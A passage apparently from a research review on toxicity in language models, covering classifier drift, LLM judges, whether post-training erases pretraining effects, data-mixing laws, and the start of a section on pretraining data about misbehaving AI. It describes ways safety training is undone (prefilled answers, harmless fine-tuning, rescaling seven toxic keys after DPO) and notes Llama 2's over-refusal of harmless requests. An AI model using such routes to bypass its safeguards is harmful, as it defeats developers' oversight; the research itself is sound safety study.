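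Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models on HELM, the Stanford benchmark, which had been running for about six months. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the furthest, from 35th to 23rd, where 1st is the least toxic, though its toxic fraction fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. After rescoring, the models ranked 23rd to 34th all had toxic fractions between about 9% and 10%, so a small change could move a model past many others. The least toxic models hardly moved.

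Drift matters much less within a single experiment. If researchers score all their models' outputs at about the same time, an update can't explain why the filtered models scored lower, so drift doesn't undermine the main comparisons by Welbl and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues. Drift can distort comparisons between papers from different years, but it can't explain differences as large as the one between GPT-2 and OpenAI's models of 2023.

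Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and rescore older outputs before comparing new methods with them. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they suggest scoring a fixed set of texts each time and rescoring every model if those scores change.

### What closes with Perspective API

This rescoring will be impossible with Perspective API after 31 December 2026. The closure notice offers no help with migration and gives reduced demand for a standalone tool, due to advances in AI, as the reason. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for larger quotas in February 2026, so researchers with many stored outputs may not be able to score them all before the end of the year.

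Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They argue that no one will ever be able to verify those results after the API closes. Researchers will also be unable to find out why the API was biased. Jigsaw did not publish details of its annotators or all of its training data, so outsiders could measure the difference in scores between dialects but not trace it to the annotators, their instructions or the comments they rated.

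To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. The datasets include RealToxicityPrompts and a set of about 197,000 texts connected with the experiments by Korbak and colleagues. The team published each score with its query date and a text identifier, but not the text itself. Anyone with the original datasets can run a new classifier on them and compare its scores with Perspective's, but can't use the archive to score a new model's output.

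For the longer term, Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a replacement. Two would directly address the problems in pretraining research. Every result should come from a specific version that others can use again, and no tool should both label the training data and grade the resulting models. They also want scores to reflect how much people agree, with input from the communities most affected. As a first step, they propose that three academic associations set up a permanent working group with its own funding. Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that Meta transferred to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, is a precedent. They also ask Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines.

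Hartmann and colleagues go further and claim that Perspective API was never fit for its central role. Much of their evidence is about its use for other purposes. In one study they cite, for example, it did poorly at identifying political incivility in tweets from members of Congress, with an F1 score of at most 0.33. Such evidence is a good reason not to use a toxicity score as a measure of incivility or hate speech, but it doesn't overturn the finding that human ratings of language models' output broadly follow the score. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that the API's faults were easier to find because Jigsaw published more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs.

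### The remaining classifiers

Detoxify avoids drift because researchers can download a copy that never changes. But Unitary trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it shares Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and probably some of its biases. According to its documentation, it tends to rate swearing as toxic whatever the author's intention. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. A fixed classifier will also miss new slurs, so its maintainers would have to release updates while keeping the old versions available.

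According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier offers both a fixed version and a clear account of what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model, so it could change without notice, as Perspective API did. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are open models that take their definition from a written policy. Researchers can therefore choose the definition, but those who write different policies will get different measurements.

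Switching classifiers can change which texts count as toxic. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four classifiers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Perspective API and a classifier trained on ToxiGen had a kappa of 0.331 on RealToxicityPrompts and only 0.080 on ToxiGen itself. Agreement between Perspective API and a third classifier was close to zero on all four benchmarks. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a classifier built to detect harmful advice should not flag the same texts as one built to detect rudeness. Even so, a researcher who switches classifiers can't treat the new scores as a continuation of the old ones.

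### Language models as judges

Another option is to ask a large language model to rate the text. Koh, Kim and colleagues proposed an early version of this in *Can LLMs Recognize Toxicity?* They argued that ordinary classifiers depend on the definition of toxicity in their training data and perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, whereas a language model can apply whatever definition the researcher gives it. A language model can also rate severity, which a classifier's probability does not measure. That was the main reason *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, used a language model instead of Perspective API.

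Early evidence was mixed on whether language models' toxicity ratings agree with people's. *RTP-LX* (2024) tested ten models on toxic text in many languages. Their accuracy was usually acceptable, but their ratings of overall toxicity agreed poorly with human ratings, and they struggled with subtle harms such as microaggressions. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* cites a result in which GPT-4 Turbo's ratings closely matched people's on the English part of the same dataset.

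Judges based on newer models do much better, at least on short English sentences. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 120 judges, built from ten models with different prompts and rating scales. The judges rated 521 sentences for toxicity, and 15 people rated each sentence from 1 to 7. On average, a judge's mean rating differed from the human mean by 0.16 points. Perspective API rated the sentences 0.82 points too low and Detoxify 1.03 points too low.

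The comparison is unfair to the classifiers because it treats their probabilities as measures of severity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted scores from 0 to 1 into ratings from 1 to 7. A somewhat unpleasant sentence might have an average human rating of 4 even if only 3 in 10 readers would call it toxic. A classifier that correctly gave it 0.3 would get a rating of 2.8, an apparent error of 1.2 points. Comparing how people and each classifier ranked the sentences would have avoided this problem.

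The test sentences also came from a language model, Grok 4.1, and the researchers left out the most toxic ones to protect the raters. Judges may find such sentences easier to score than badly written forum posts or the broken text that a small base model produces.

Judges can also introduce new variation. Changing only the rating scale shifted the average rating by up to 0.93 points, and changing only the model shifted it by up to 0.53. A scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the problems with scales, perhaps because the models treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. No model was consistently the best. GLM-5.3, for example, ranked first in four of the toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35%.

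A judge that runs on a company's servers can change or disappear, just as Perspective API did. An open model avoids this if researchers save the exact version and publish the prompt and the rating scale. Cost also limits the choice of judge, since a full benchmark run produces millions of continuations. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* used a small open Gemma model because a more accurate one from OpenAI would have cost nearly ten times as much.

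### Rescoring stored outputs

To find out how much of the measured effect is real, researchers could rescore stored outputs from filtered and unfiltered models with several fixed, open classifiers. At least one should be a classifier that wasn't used to select the training data. People should then rate a sample without knowing which model produced each text. Until the end of 2026, researchers can also add new Perspective scores to help compare the results with the older literature.

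The sample has to include texts that the classifier did not flag. If f is the share of outputs that it flags,

true toxic share = f × (toxic share of flagged texts) + (1 − f) × (toxic share of unflagged texts).

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a model's outputs, and 40% of the flagged outputs and 0.5% of the rest are toxic. The true share of toxic outputs is 0.4% + 0.495%, or about 0.9%. More than half of the toxic outputs are unflagged, but people would have to read about 200 unflagged outputs to find one. A language-model judge could pick out the most suspicious ones for extra sampling, and the researchers could weight the ratings afterwards, as Welbl and colleagues did.

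If human raters and the independent classifiers find roughly the same reduction in toxicity as the original classifier, the published effects of filtering are about right. If the reduction is large only on the classifier used to filter the training data, the filtered models have mainly learned to avoid what that classifier flags.

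## Whether post-training removes the effect of pretraining data

Most people use language models only after post-training. If post-training makes every assistant equally polite in ordinary use, it makes little difference there whether the developer removed toxic text from the pretraining data, labelled it or added more. But one assistant could still be easier than another to turn abusive with a hostile prompt or further training.

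### Llama 2's near-zero scores

Meta's developers chose not to filter toxic text out of the pretraining data for Llama 2, a family of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and relied on post-training instead (*Llama 2*, 2023). They wanted the base models to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and worried that heavy filtering would accidentally remove some demographic groups from the data. They also expected a model that had learned from toxic text to need fewer examples during safety training. *Llama 2* later states that less heavily filtered models did need fewer, but gives no figures.

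By their measure, the corpus contained little toxic text to remove. They ran the HateBERT classifier on a 10% sample, and about 0.2% of the English documents scored 0.5 or higher. Each document's score was the average over its lines, so a long page with a few abusive lines would have counted as clean. The 0.2% figure is therefore not comparable with the 0.6% that Welbl and colleagues found in C4 using Perspective API.

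The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs on ToxiGen for Llama 2 and two rival open models, before and after post-training by their own developers.

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 14.53% | 7.89% |
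| MPT, 7 billion | 22.32% | 16.33% |

These figures are the strongest evidence for the view that post-training erases the effect of pretraining data. The chat models' rates were at most 0.02%, so filtering the data could not have lowered them by more than 0.02 percentage points. The 13-billion-parameter model was the most toxic of the four before post-training and had a rate of 0.00% afterwards.

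Falcon and MPT show that post-training doesn't automatically remove the effect of pretraining data. The toxicity gap between them was 7.8 points before post-training and 8.4 points after. The similarity may be a coincidence, since different companies post-trained them and Falcon's answers tended to be only a sentence or two long. Still, some post-training leaves a lot of toxicity in the model.

Meta's post-training was unusually thorough for an open model at the time. It used about 100,000 safety examples for preference training alone, and more than 350 people took part in adversarial testing. But adding more safety data also made the model refuse more harmless requests, especially ones that looked dangerous, such as asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

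A score near zero can also hide a difference between models. Suppose two models produce toxic output at rates of 20% and 10%, and post-training makes it 1,000 times rarer in both. The first model is still twice as toxic, at 0.02% compared with 0.01%, but a researcher would need roughly 235,000 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harder tests can find problems that ToxiGen misses. Human raters found safety violations in around 4% of the 34-billion-parameter chat model's answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, although many of these violations would have had nothing to do with toxicity.

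### Starting early or switching late

Korbak and colleagues tested whether a model that starts with ordinary pretraining can catch up with one that has toxicity labels from the beginning. They copied their ordinary model after 50% and after 90% of its training tokens, then trained each copy on the remaining text with conditional training. They repeated this for their other four methods. The text and its order stayed the same, so the main difference was when the model began to learn from the toxicity scores.

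Models that started late, either halfway through the training tokens or with 10% remaining, stayed more toxic than models trained with the same method from the start. This held for every method the researchers used, and the gap was wider for the later start. The paper gives exact figures for the personal data task, where conditional training scored 0.0013 for unwanted output when used from the start, 0.0018 when introduced at the halfway point and 0.0023 when introduced at 90%.

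Korbak and colleagues also repeated their automated attack with adversarial prompts on the models that switched to conditional training late. Conditional training from the start always gave better protection than switching for the last 10% of training, and usually better than switching halfway. In the test on personal data, the attack needed ten rounds to do as much damage to the model trained with labels from the start as it did in one round to a model that switched late.

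Even the shorter correction, which took up the last 10% of training, was long compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers cite earlier projects that used between 0.1% and 1.6% of their training budget for fine-tuning, so the correction's share was 6 to 100 times as large. Ordinary fine-tuning might therefore be even less effective.

But the comparison isn't entirely fair to post-training. The late starters learned from ordinary web text with markers added, whereas post-training uses examples that teach the desired behaviour directly, so each token could easily have a larger effect. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. Meta relied heavily on reinforcement learning for Llama 2, whose smallest version is more than 50 times the size of these 124-million-parameter models.

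The experiment also can't separate the timing of the labels from their quantity. A model that switched to conditional training at 90% had first learned to produce toxic text, but it had also trained on far less text labelled good or bad. Toxicity under conditional training was still falling when training ended, so the smaller amount of labelled text could explain much of the gap. A useful control would be to keep training the models that switched late until they had processed as much labelled text as the model trained with labels from the start.

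### How preference optimisation bypasses toxicity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT2-medium, a 24-layer version of GPT-2, before and after post-training with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Part of each layer consists of 4,096 pairs of vectors, known as keys and values. A key determines how strongly its pair responds to the text so far, and the value makes certain words more likely to come next. If x is the layer's representation of the text, this part of the layer adds

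Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

to it, where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of pair i. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative numbers into something close to zero.

To find the pairs responsible for toxicity, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's representations of online comments, and it distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then looked for values that pointed in nearly the same direction as the classifier's weights. The words these values promoted most included swear words and insults such as "idiots" and "losers". Subtracting just one of these values during generation noticeably reduced toxicity, which confirmed that the researchers had found part of the cause.

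The DPO training data consisted of pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the other came from a version of GPT-2 steered towards toxicity. Training took about 6,000 pairs.

DPO more than halved the toxicity score but barely changed the parameters. The cosine similarity between the old and new parameters, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout the model. The toxic values were still there but had less effect because the same prompts now activated their keys more weakly.

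Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in x, away from the toxic keys. Most of the values in those layers had moved in the opposite direction to this shift, but they still contributed to it because an inactive pair usually has a slightly negative response, and multiplying a value by a negative response reverses its direction.

If DPO only made the toxic keys respond more weakly, making them more sensitive should bring the toxicity back. For example, if DPO reduced x · k from 1 to 0.1, multiplying the key by 10 would restore it to 1. The researchers did this to just seven keys. The table gives average toxicity scores on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

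| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Original, one toxic value subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, seven toxic keys multiplied by 10 | 0.458 | 23.3 |

The last row is good evidence that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, but this may not hold for all post-training. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small because DPO penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Longer training, or a method without this penalty, might alter the toxic values.

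They also studied only one base model, so their results can't show how much the pretraining data matters. A model trained on filtered text might have fewer or weaker toxic values, and so be less toxic when the bypass fails. But it might instead develop similar values from the milder text the filter lets through.

### When further fine-tuning weakens safety training

A bypass can fail without anyone trying to break it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two assistants on ordinary, harmless instruction data, and both became more likely to carry out harmful requests. One was the smallest Llama 2 chat model, whose toxicity rate on ToxiGen had been 0.00%. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports a similar problem with some specialised data, such as cybersecurity text, even though the models' general abilities hardly changed.

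These results fit the idea of a bypass, but Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be helpful conflicts with learning to refuse.

Carrying out a harmful request is also different from being toxic. In the same work, Qi and colleagues ran Perspective API on 100 harmful answers they had used to attack the models, and only 17 scored 0.7 or more. An assistant could therefore stop refusing dangerous requests without starting to insult people.

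### Whether the difference survives in recent models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that differences in pretraining data can still affect a model's behaviour after post-training, but not always in the direction that supporters of filtering would expect. In the most direct test of toxicity, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, models trained with and without 4chan posts were almost equally toxic after identical supervised fine-tuning, but after identical DPO the models trained with the posts were less toxic.

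Post-training can hide the effect of pretraining data on how models respond to harmful requests, and later training can bring it back. The post-trained models from Maini and colleagues looked equally safe at first, but after further training on harmless mathematics, the models with safety pretraining were safer than the others.

*Deep Ignorance* reports no consistent benefit for models from the same project under deliberate fine-tuning attacks. The two results may be compatible, because pretraining could protect a model from accidental damage but not from someone determined to undo its safety training.

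*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with 1.7 billion parameters. One had ordinary pretraining, one was the safety-pretrained model from Maini and colleagues, and one was trained on text with a short safety verdict after every passage of about 100 words. After post-training, all three had attack success rates near zero on direct harmful requests. They differed in how well they resisted other attacks, such as writing the first few words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. The model trained with safety verdicts resisted best, but its fine-tuning data also contained safety verdicts, so its resistance can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

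Jinhan Li and colleagues had more control in an artificial experiment with 135-million-parameter models. They invented drugs and effects, and counted text as harmful if it started from a dangerous effect and named a drug that causes it, and as safe if it started from the drug and warned of the effect. After fine-tuning, every model refused direct harmful requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the researchers supplied the start of the answer, and after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

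| Change to the pretraining data | Answer started by attacker | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful text rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful text removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |
| All text about dangerous effects removed | Near zero | Near zero |

The models looked equally safe on direct requests, but their pretraining data strongly affected how they responded to attacks. Removing only the harmful text didn't work well because a model that had learned "drug B leads to heart failure" could work out the answer to "What causes heart failure?" Removing everything about dangerous effects solved this problem but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

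It isn't clear how far this applies to toxicity, because the attacks in this experiment recovered specific facts. But a toxicity filter could leave a similar gap, since insults can be made up of ordinary words.

### Giving different base models the same post-training

Researchers could settle the question by pretraining several models that differ only in how much toxic text they learn from, then giving them all the same modern post-training. Clean text of similar quality would replace any text removed, so that every model trains on the same number of tokens. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) already uses toxicity filtering and DPO as separate baselines, with Lee and colleagues' preference data for DPO. The new experiment would apply DPO to both the filtered and unfiltered models.

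The researchers would measure toxicity in the base models, then after post-training, and again after fine-tuning on a harmless task such as mathematics. Each test should include ordinary prompts, provocative prompts and direct requests for abusive text, with enough samples to detect differences between very low rates of toxicity.

Suppose the unfiltered and filtered base models produce toxic text 40% and 20% of the time, and post-training reduces both rates to 0.1%. If both rates stay there after the mathematics training, post-training has removed the effect of the data for most practical purposes. If they rise to 10% and 5%, post-training only hid the effect. If the filtered model's rate rises further than the unfiltered model's, that would support the argument for keeping toxic text in the data.

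Lee and colleagues' method could help explain the result. Researchers could look for toxic values in each post-trained model and make the matching keys more sensitive. If toxicity returned in the unfiltered model but not in the filtered one, filtering would have removed something that post-training leaves in place.

A company that keeps its model's parameters private and doesn't let customers fine-tune it would care most about the results straight after post-training. The results after further fine-tuning matter more for a developer that publishes its model's parameters, because it can't control how other people fine-tune the model.

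## Whether toxic output can be predicted from the share of toxic text

No published formula appears to predict how much of a language model's output will be toxic from the share of toxic text in its training data, although researchers can already make similar predictions about a model's loss. With a reliable formula, a developer could estimate whether a corpus that is 1% toxic would lead to output that is 0.1%, 1% or 5% toxic, and could choose a filter without training a model for every threshold.

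### How a data mixing law works

A data mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the proportions of the sources in its training data. Researchers train small models on several mixtures, fit the formula to the results, and use it to estimate the loss for mixtures that nobody has tried. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed one of the first:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ rⱼ)

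Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text from source i, and rⱼ is the proportion of source j in the training data. The other symbols are constants to fit. cᵢ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the mixture, kᵢ scales the part that does, and tᵢⱼ measures how much training on source j affects predictions of source i. If tᵢⱼ is negative, more text from source j lowers the loss on source i.

If c is 2, k is 1, and the only source that matters has t = −2, the loss is 3 without that source, 2.61 when it makes up a quarter of the data, and 2.37 when it makes up half. The second quarter lowers the loss less than the first. Ye and colleagues preferred this form to the power laws common in the field because a power law would predict an infinite loss on any source missing from the training data, whereas real models have a finite loss on unfamiliar text.

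The formula was fitted to 24 mixtures of computer code, web pages and books, then used to predict the results for eight others. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

### Regression and larger models

A developer can also make predictions without choosing a formula. In *REGMIX*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each on different mixtures of 17 sources. They then trained a regression model, made of many decision trees, to predict each model's loss on web pages from its mixture. When they tested it on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, trained on new mixtures, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Training all 512 small models took about 2% of the computation needed for one large model.

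The method assumes that the best mixture for small models is also the best for large ones, which may not be true. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), reports that code and mathematics can help most in short training runs, while more varied web text may matter more in long ones.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, therefore added model size and the number of training tokens to the formula. They fitted it to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested it on models with 3 and 7 billion. The simpler of their two versions predicted loss with an average error of 0.3% on C4 and 1.2% on code.

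*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a theory of why sources of training data affect one another. Most sources teach the same basic skills, but their specialised skills compete for the model's limited capacity. Adding more of one source can therefore make the model worse at predicting text from another.

### Why a predicted loss is not a toxicity rate

All these methods predict loss. Dai and Zheng acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to translate predicted loss into task performance. The problem is worse for toxicity because loss is an average over every token in a text, while a single word can make the text toxic.

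Suppose a toxic document of 200 tokens contains one insult. If a change in the mixture makes the model ten times as likely to write the insult at that point, raising its probability from 0.1% to 1%, the loss on the document falls by only ln(10)/200, or about 0.012 per token. Ye and colleagues' formula had errors between 0.007 and 0.037, so it could miss a change of this size.

The regression method could predict toxicity instead of loss, because it works with any measured target. But it relies on tiny models, and results from very small models seem to underestimate the toxicity of larger ones. The method also works best for ranking mixtures, and a developer can't tell from a ranking whether the toxicity rate will be 2% or 0.02%.

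### Estimating rates from the filtering experiments

The experiments by Welbl and colleagues come close to providing a curve, since they trained the same model on four versions of C4. They published the probability P that at least one of 25 unprompted samples is toxic. If the samples are independent, the toxicity rate per sample is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/25).

The table shows the results of applying this formula to their figures. It also shows how much of the remaining text scored above other cutoffs, calculated from the share of documents that each filter removed.

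| Training data | Documents above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.2 | 0.5 or more | At least one toxic sample in 25 | Estimated rate per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 78% | 43% | 15% | 0.6% | 16% | 0.70% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 75% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0.38% |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 63% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0.47% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0.16% |

None of the three filtered corpora contains a document scoring 0.5 or more, yet all three models produced toxic text, and at different rates. The share of documents above 0.5 therefore can't be a sufficient measure of exposure. Lowering the cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because at 0.05 the first two corpora look almost the same, even though filtering at 0.2 nearly halved the toxicity rate.

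The results also don't fit a simple curve, because the model filtered at 0.1 was more toxic than the one filtered at 0.2. Expected maximum toxicity was also higher for the first model, at 0.32 compared with 0.30. Welbl and colleagues evaluated 100,000 unprompted sentences, so sampling error should be small. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, but testing it would require repeated runs.

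In GPT-2's training data, 4.3% of documents were toxic, seven times the share in C4. GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic sample in 25, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.6% per sample, only 2.3 times that of the unfiltered C4 model. A straight line through these two models would predict a rate of 0.55% with no toxic documents, which is higher than the rate for any of the filtered models. But GPT-2 differs from the C4 models in more than its data.

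C4's 0.6% rate of toxic documents is not directly comparable to the model's 0.70% rate of toxic samples, because a document can run to hundreds of words and the samples were only 20 tokens long. If a tenth of the passages in each toxic document were toxic, those documents would make only 0.06% of all passages toxic. Toxic passages in other documents would add to that. An unprompted sample normally resembles the opening of a document, so a fairer comparison would score the first 20 tokens of each training document.

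The inversion may also give rates that are too high. DeepMind published both kinds of figure for its Gopher models, which allows a rough check. The formula gives 0.89% for the smallest model and 0.65% for the largest, but DeepMind directly measured 0.6% and 0.4%. The ratio between the two models is similar either way, so the relative differences in the table are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

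### What shape the curve might have

*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) includes a proof that gives some idea of what to expect. If a sufficiently flexible model is trained on several sources that have the same openings, its predictions are close to an average of how each source continues those openings, weighted by the sources' shares of the data.

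When the openings differ, Bayes' rule changes the weights. Suppose toxic text makes up a share r of the data, and an opening has probability a in toxic text and b in clean text. The weight on the toxic source is then

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

For a simple illustration, assume that the toxic source always continues with toxic text and the clean source never does. A hostile opening is 20 times as common in the toxic source, and a mild opening is 20 times as common in the clean one. An ideal model would have these toxicity rates:

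| Toxic share of training text | No prompt | Hostile opening | Mild opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 17% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | 1.2% |

Without a prompt, the rate of toxic output rises linearly with the share of toxic text in the pretraining data, but after a hostile prompt it rises quickly and then levels off, because the prompt already makes toxic text likely. A single curve therefore can't predict toxicity for every use of a model, and one fitted to hostile prompts would greatly overestimate the toxicity of ordinary conversations.

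### A measured curve for image generators

*No Safe Dose* comes closest to providing such a curve, although it concerns unsafe images. The researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on four large corpora, and 90% of their test prompts were adversarial.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

A fitted Hill function, a curve that levels off as the share of toxic text rises, explained 94% of the variation across the seven main training conditions. The simplest such curve interpolates fairly well even without the third row. Drawn through the other three results, it gives about 25% at a share of 5%, while a straight line between the second and fourth results gives about 23%.

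The share of unsafe images also mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the corpus, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the corpus had 8 million images and 26.2% when it had 1 million. Doubling the length of training at a share of 0.6% barely changed the result. With safe prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe in every condition, much as the illustration with mild openings would suggest.

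Two findings limit what we can conclude about toxicity from the curve. First, 16.6% of the output was unsafe even when the training data contained no images labelled unsafe, and stricter filtering lowered this only to 13.6%. The model could probably combine harmless elements into an unsafe image. Second, hateful and humiliating images, the category closest to toxicity, showed no significant relationship with the share of unsafe images in the training data. Most of the increase in unsafe output came from nudity, violence and sexual content.

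Some kinds of learning may also not follow a smooth curve. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models memorized the details. Models with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing when biographies made up 25% or less of the data, but improved steadily once the share passed 30%. At a share of 20%, even showing the model each biography about 3,000 times didn't help.

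Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model uses its limited capacity where it lowers the loss most. Larger models have a lower threshold, so experiments on small models could wrongly suggest that a source has no effect. General rudeness is less likely to have such a threshold, because even DeepMind's 44-million-parameter model produced it. But a coded slur or an obscure conspiracy theory is more like a separate fact, and a model might learn it only above a certain share of the training data.

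### Forecasting behaviour from the data itself

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to use a model's activations to predict how fine-tuning would change its behaviour, without varying the share of any type of text. Before training, they ran the fine-tuning data through the model and averaged the resulting activations. They then added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and used the change in its answers as the forecast.

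The forecasts had mixed accuracy. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, an open model, on a dataset that looked harmless raised the rate at which it named the panda as its favourite animal from 13.4% to 30.0%, compared with a forecast of 25.8%. For a similar dataset favouring Ronald Reagan, the forecast was 22.0% and the actual rate was 98.4%. For one favouring New York, the forecast was an increase from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%.

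Forecasts of unsafe answers were also unreliable. The method predicted that, of four datasets, instructions without safety topics would produce the highest rate of unsafe answers, at 52.1%. The actual rate was 44.9%, lower than for both code datasets. Wang and colleagues also tried several multiples of the average and selected the best result. If "best" means closest to the actual outcome, the method would do worse when that outcome is unknown. They tested fine-tuning, not pretraining, and acknowledge that mixtures of normal and biased data would be harder to predict.

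*MixtureVitae* (2025) suggests that a curve for toxicity couldn't be used to predict other harms. It reports results for four models that differed only in their pretraining corpus, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Their toxicity rates on ToxiGen ranged from 8.1% to 12.8%. The most toxic model, trained on the English part of Common Corpus, complied with 70.6% of the harmful instructions in AdvBench, while the others complied with 85.8% to 92.1%. The corpora differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how toxicity depends on the share of toxic text.

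### What a usable curve would need

An experiment to fit a curve relating toxic output to the share of toxic text would need several model sizes, equal amounts of training and repeated runs, as would an experiment to separate the effects of data and size. It would also need enough different shares of toxic text to trace the curve, and a corpus with the full range of toxicity scores, because we could learn little about the upper end from a corpus already filtered with a blocklist.

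| Study | Different shares | Repeated runs | Several sizes | Same total training | Full range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | Four versions of C4 | None reported | No | Yes | No, after a blocklist |
| Longpre and colleagues | Seven versions of C4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | Two at each size | None reported | Three | Yes | Yes |
| *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* | Six, from 0% to 25% | Two per share | No | No, only the clean text was constant | No, sorted by source |
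| *No Safe Dose* (images) | Four at full scale | A second run for three shares | Two, for two shares | Yes | No, only safe or unsafe |

No study in the table meets all five conditions. Researchers could extend Longpre and colleagues' design by replacing the removed documents with clean ones of the same length and type, then repeating the training at two or three model sizes. The replacements should also match in quality, since quality filters also affected toxicity.

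The new study should report the toxicity rate per sample, so that readers don't have to derive it from a 25-sample figure. Detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 0.6% with 80% probability would take about 86,000 samples from each model. Researchers should also score the training text in passages as long as the samples and publish the full distribution of scores. They could then test whether an average score or a weighted count of passages predicts toxic output better than a single cutoff.

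A curve that fits existing results can still fail on new ones. The researchers should therefore leave some shares of toxic text and the largest model size out of the fitting, publish their predictions for these, and only then train the models they left out.

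## Experiments on pretraining data and other kinds of misbehaviour

Researchers have also varied training data to see how it affects deception, power-seeking and other kinds of misbehaviour. These experiments are more recent than most of those on toxicity. A classifier can recognise an insult from its words, but this doesn't work as well for deception because a lie can look exactly like an honest answer. In many of the experiments, researchers therefore describe a situation and ask the model to choose between possible actions.

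### Documents about AI systems

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. A model trained on this text might learn that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers and users intend.

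Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen text. The four main models differed in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model had the ordinary text.
- The filtered model had text without most discussion of AI. A blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including stories about malevolent machines such as HAL 9000, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
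- A third model had the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the total, in which AI systems misbehave.
- A fourth had the ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in similar situations.
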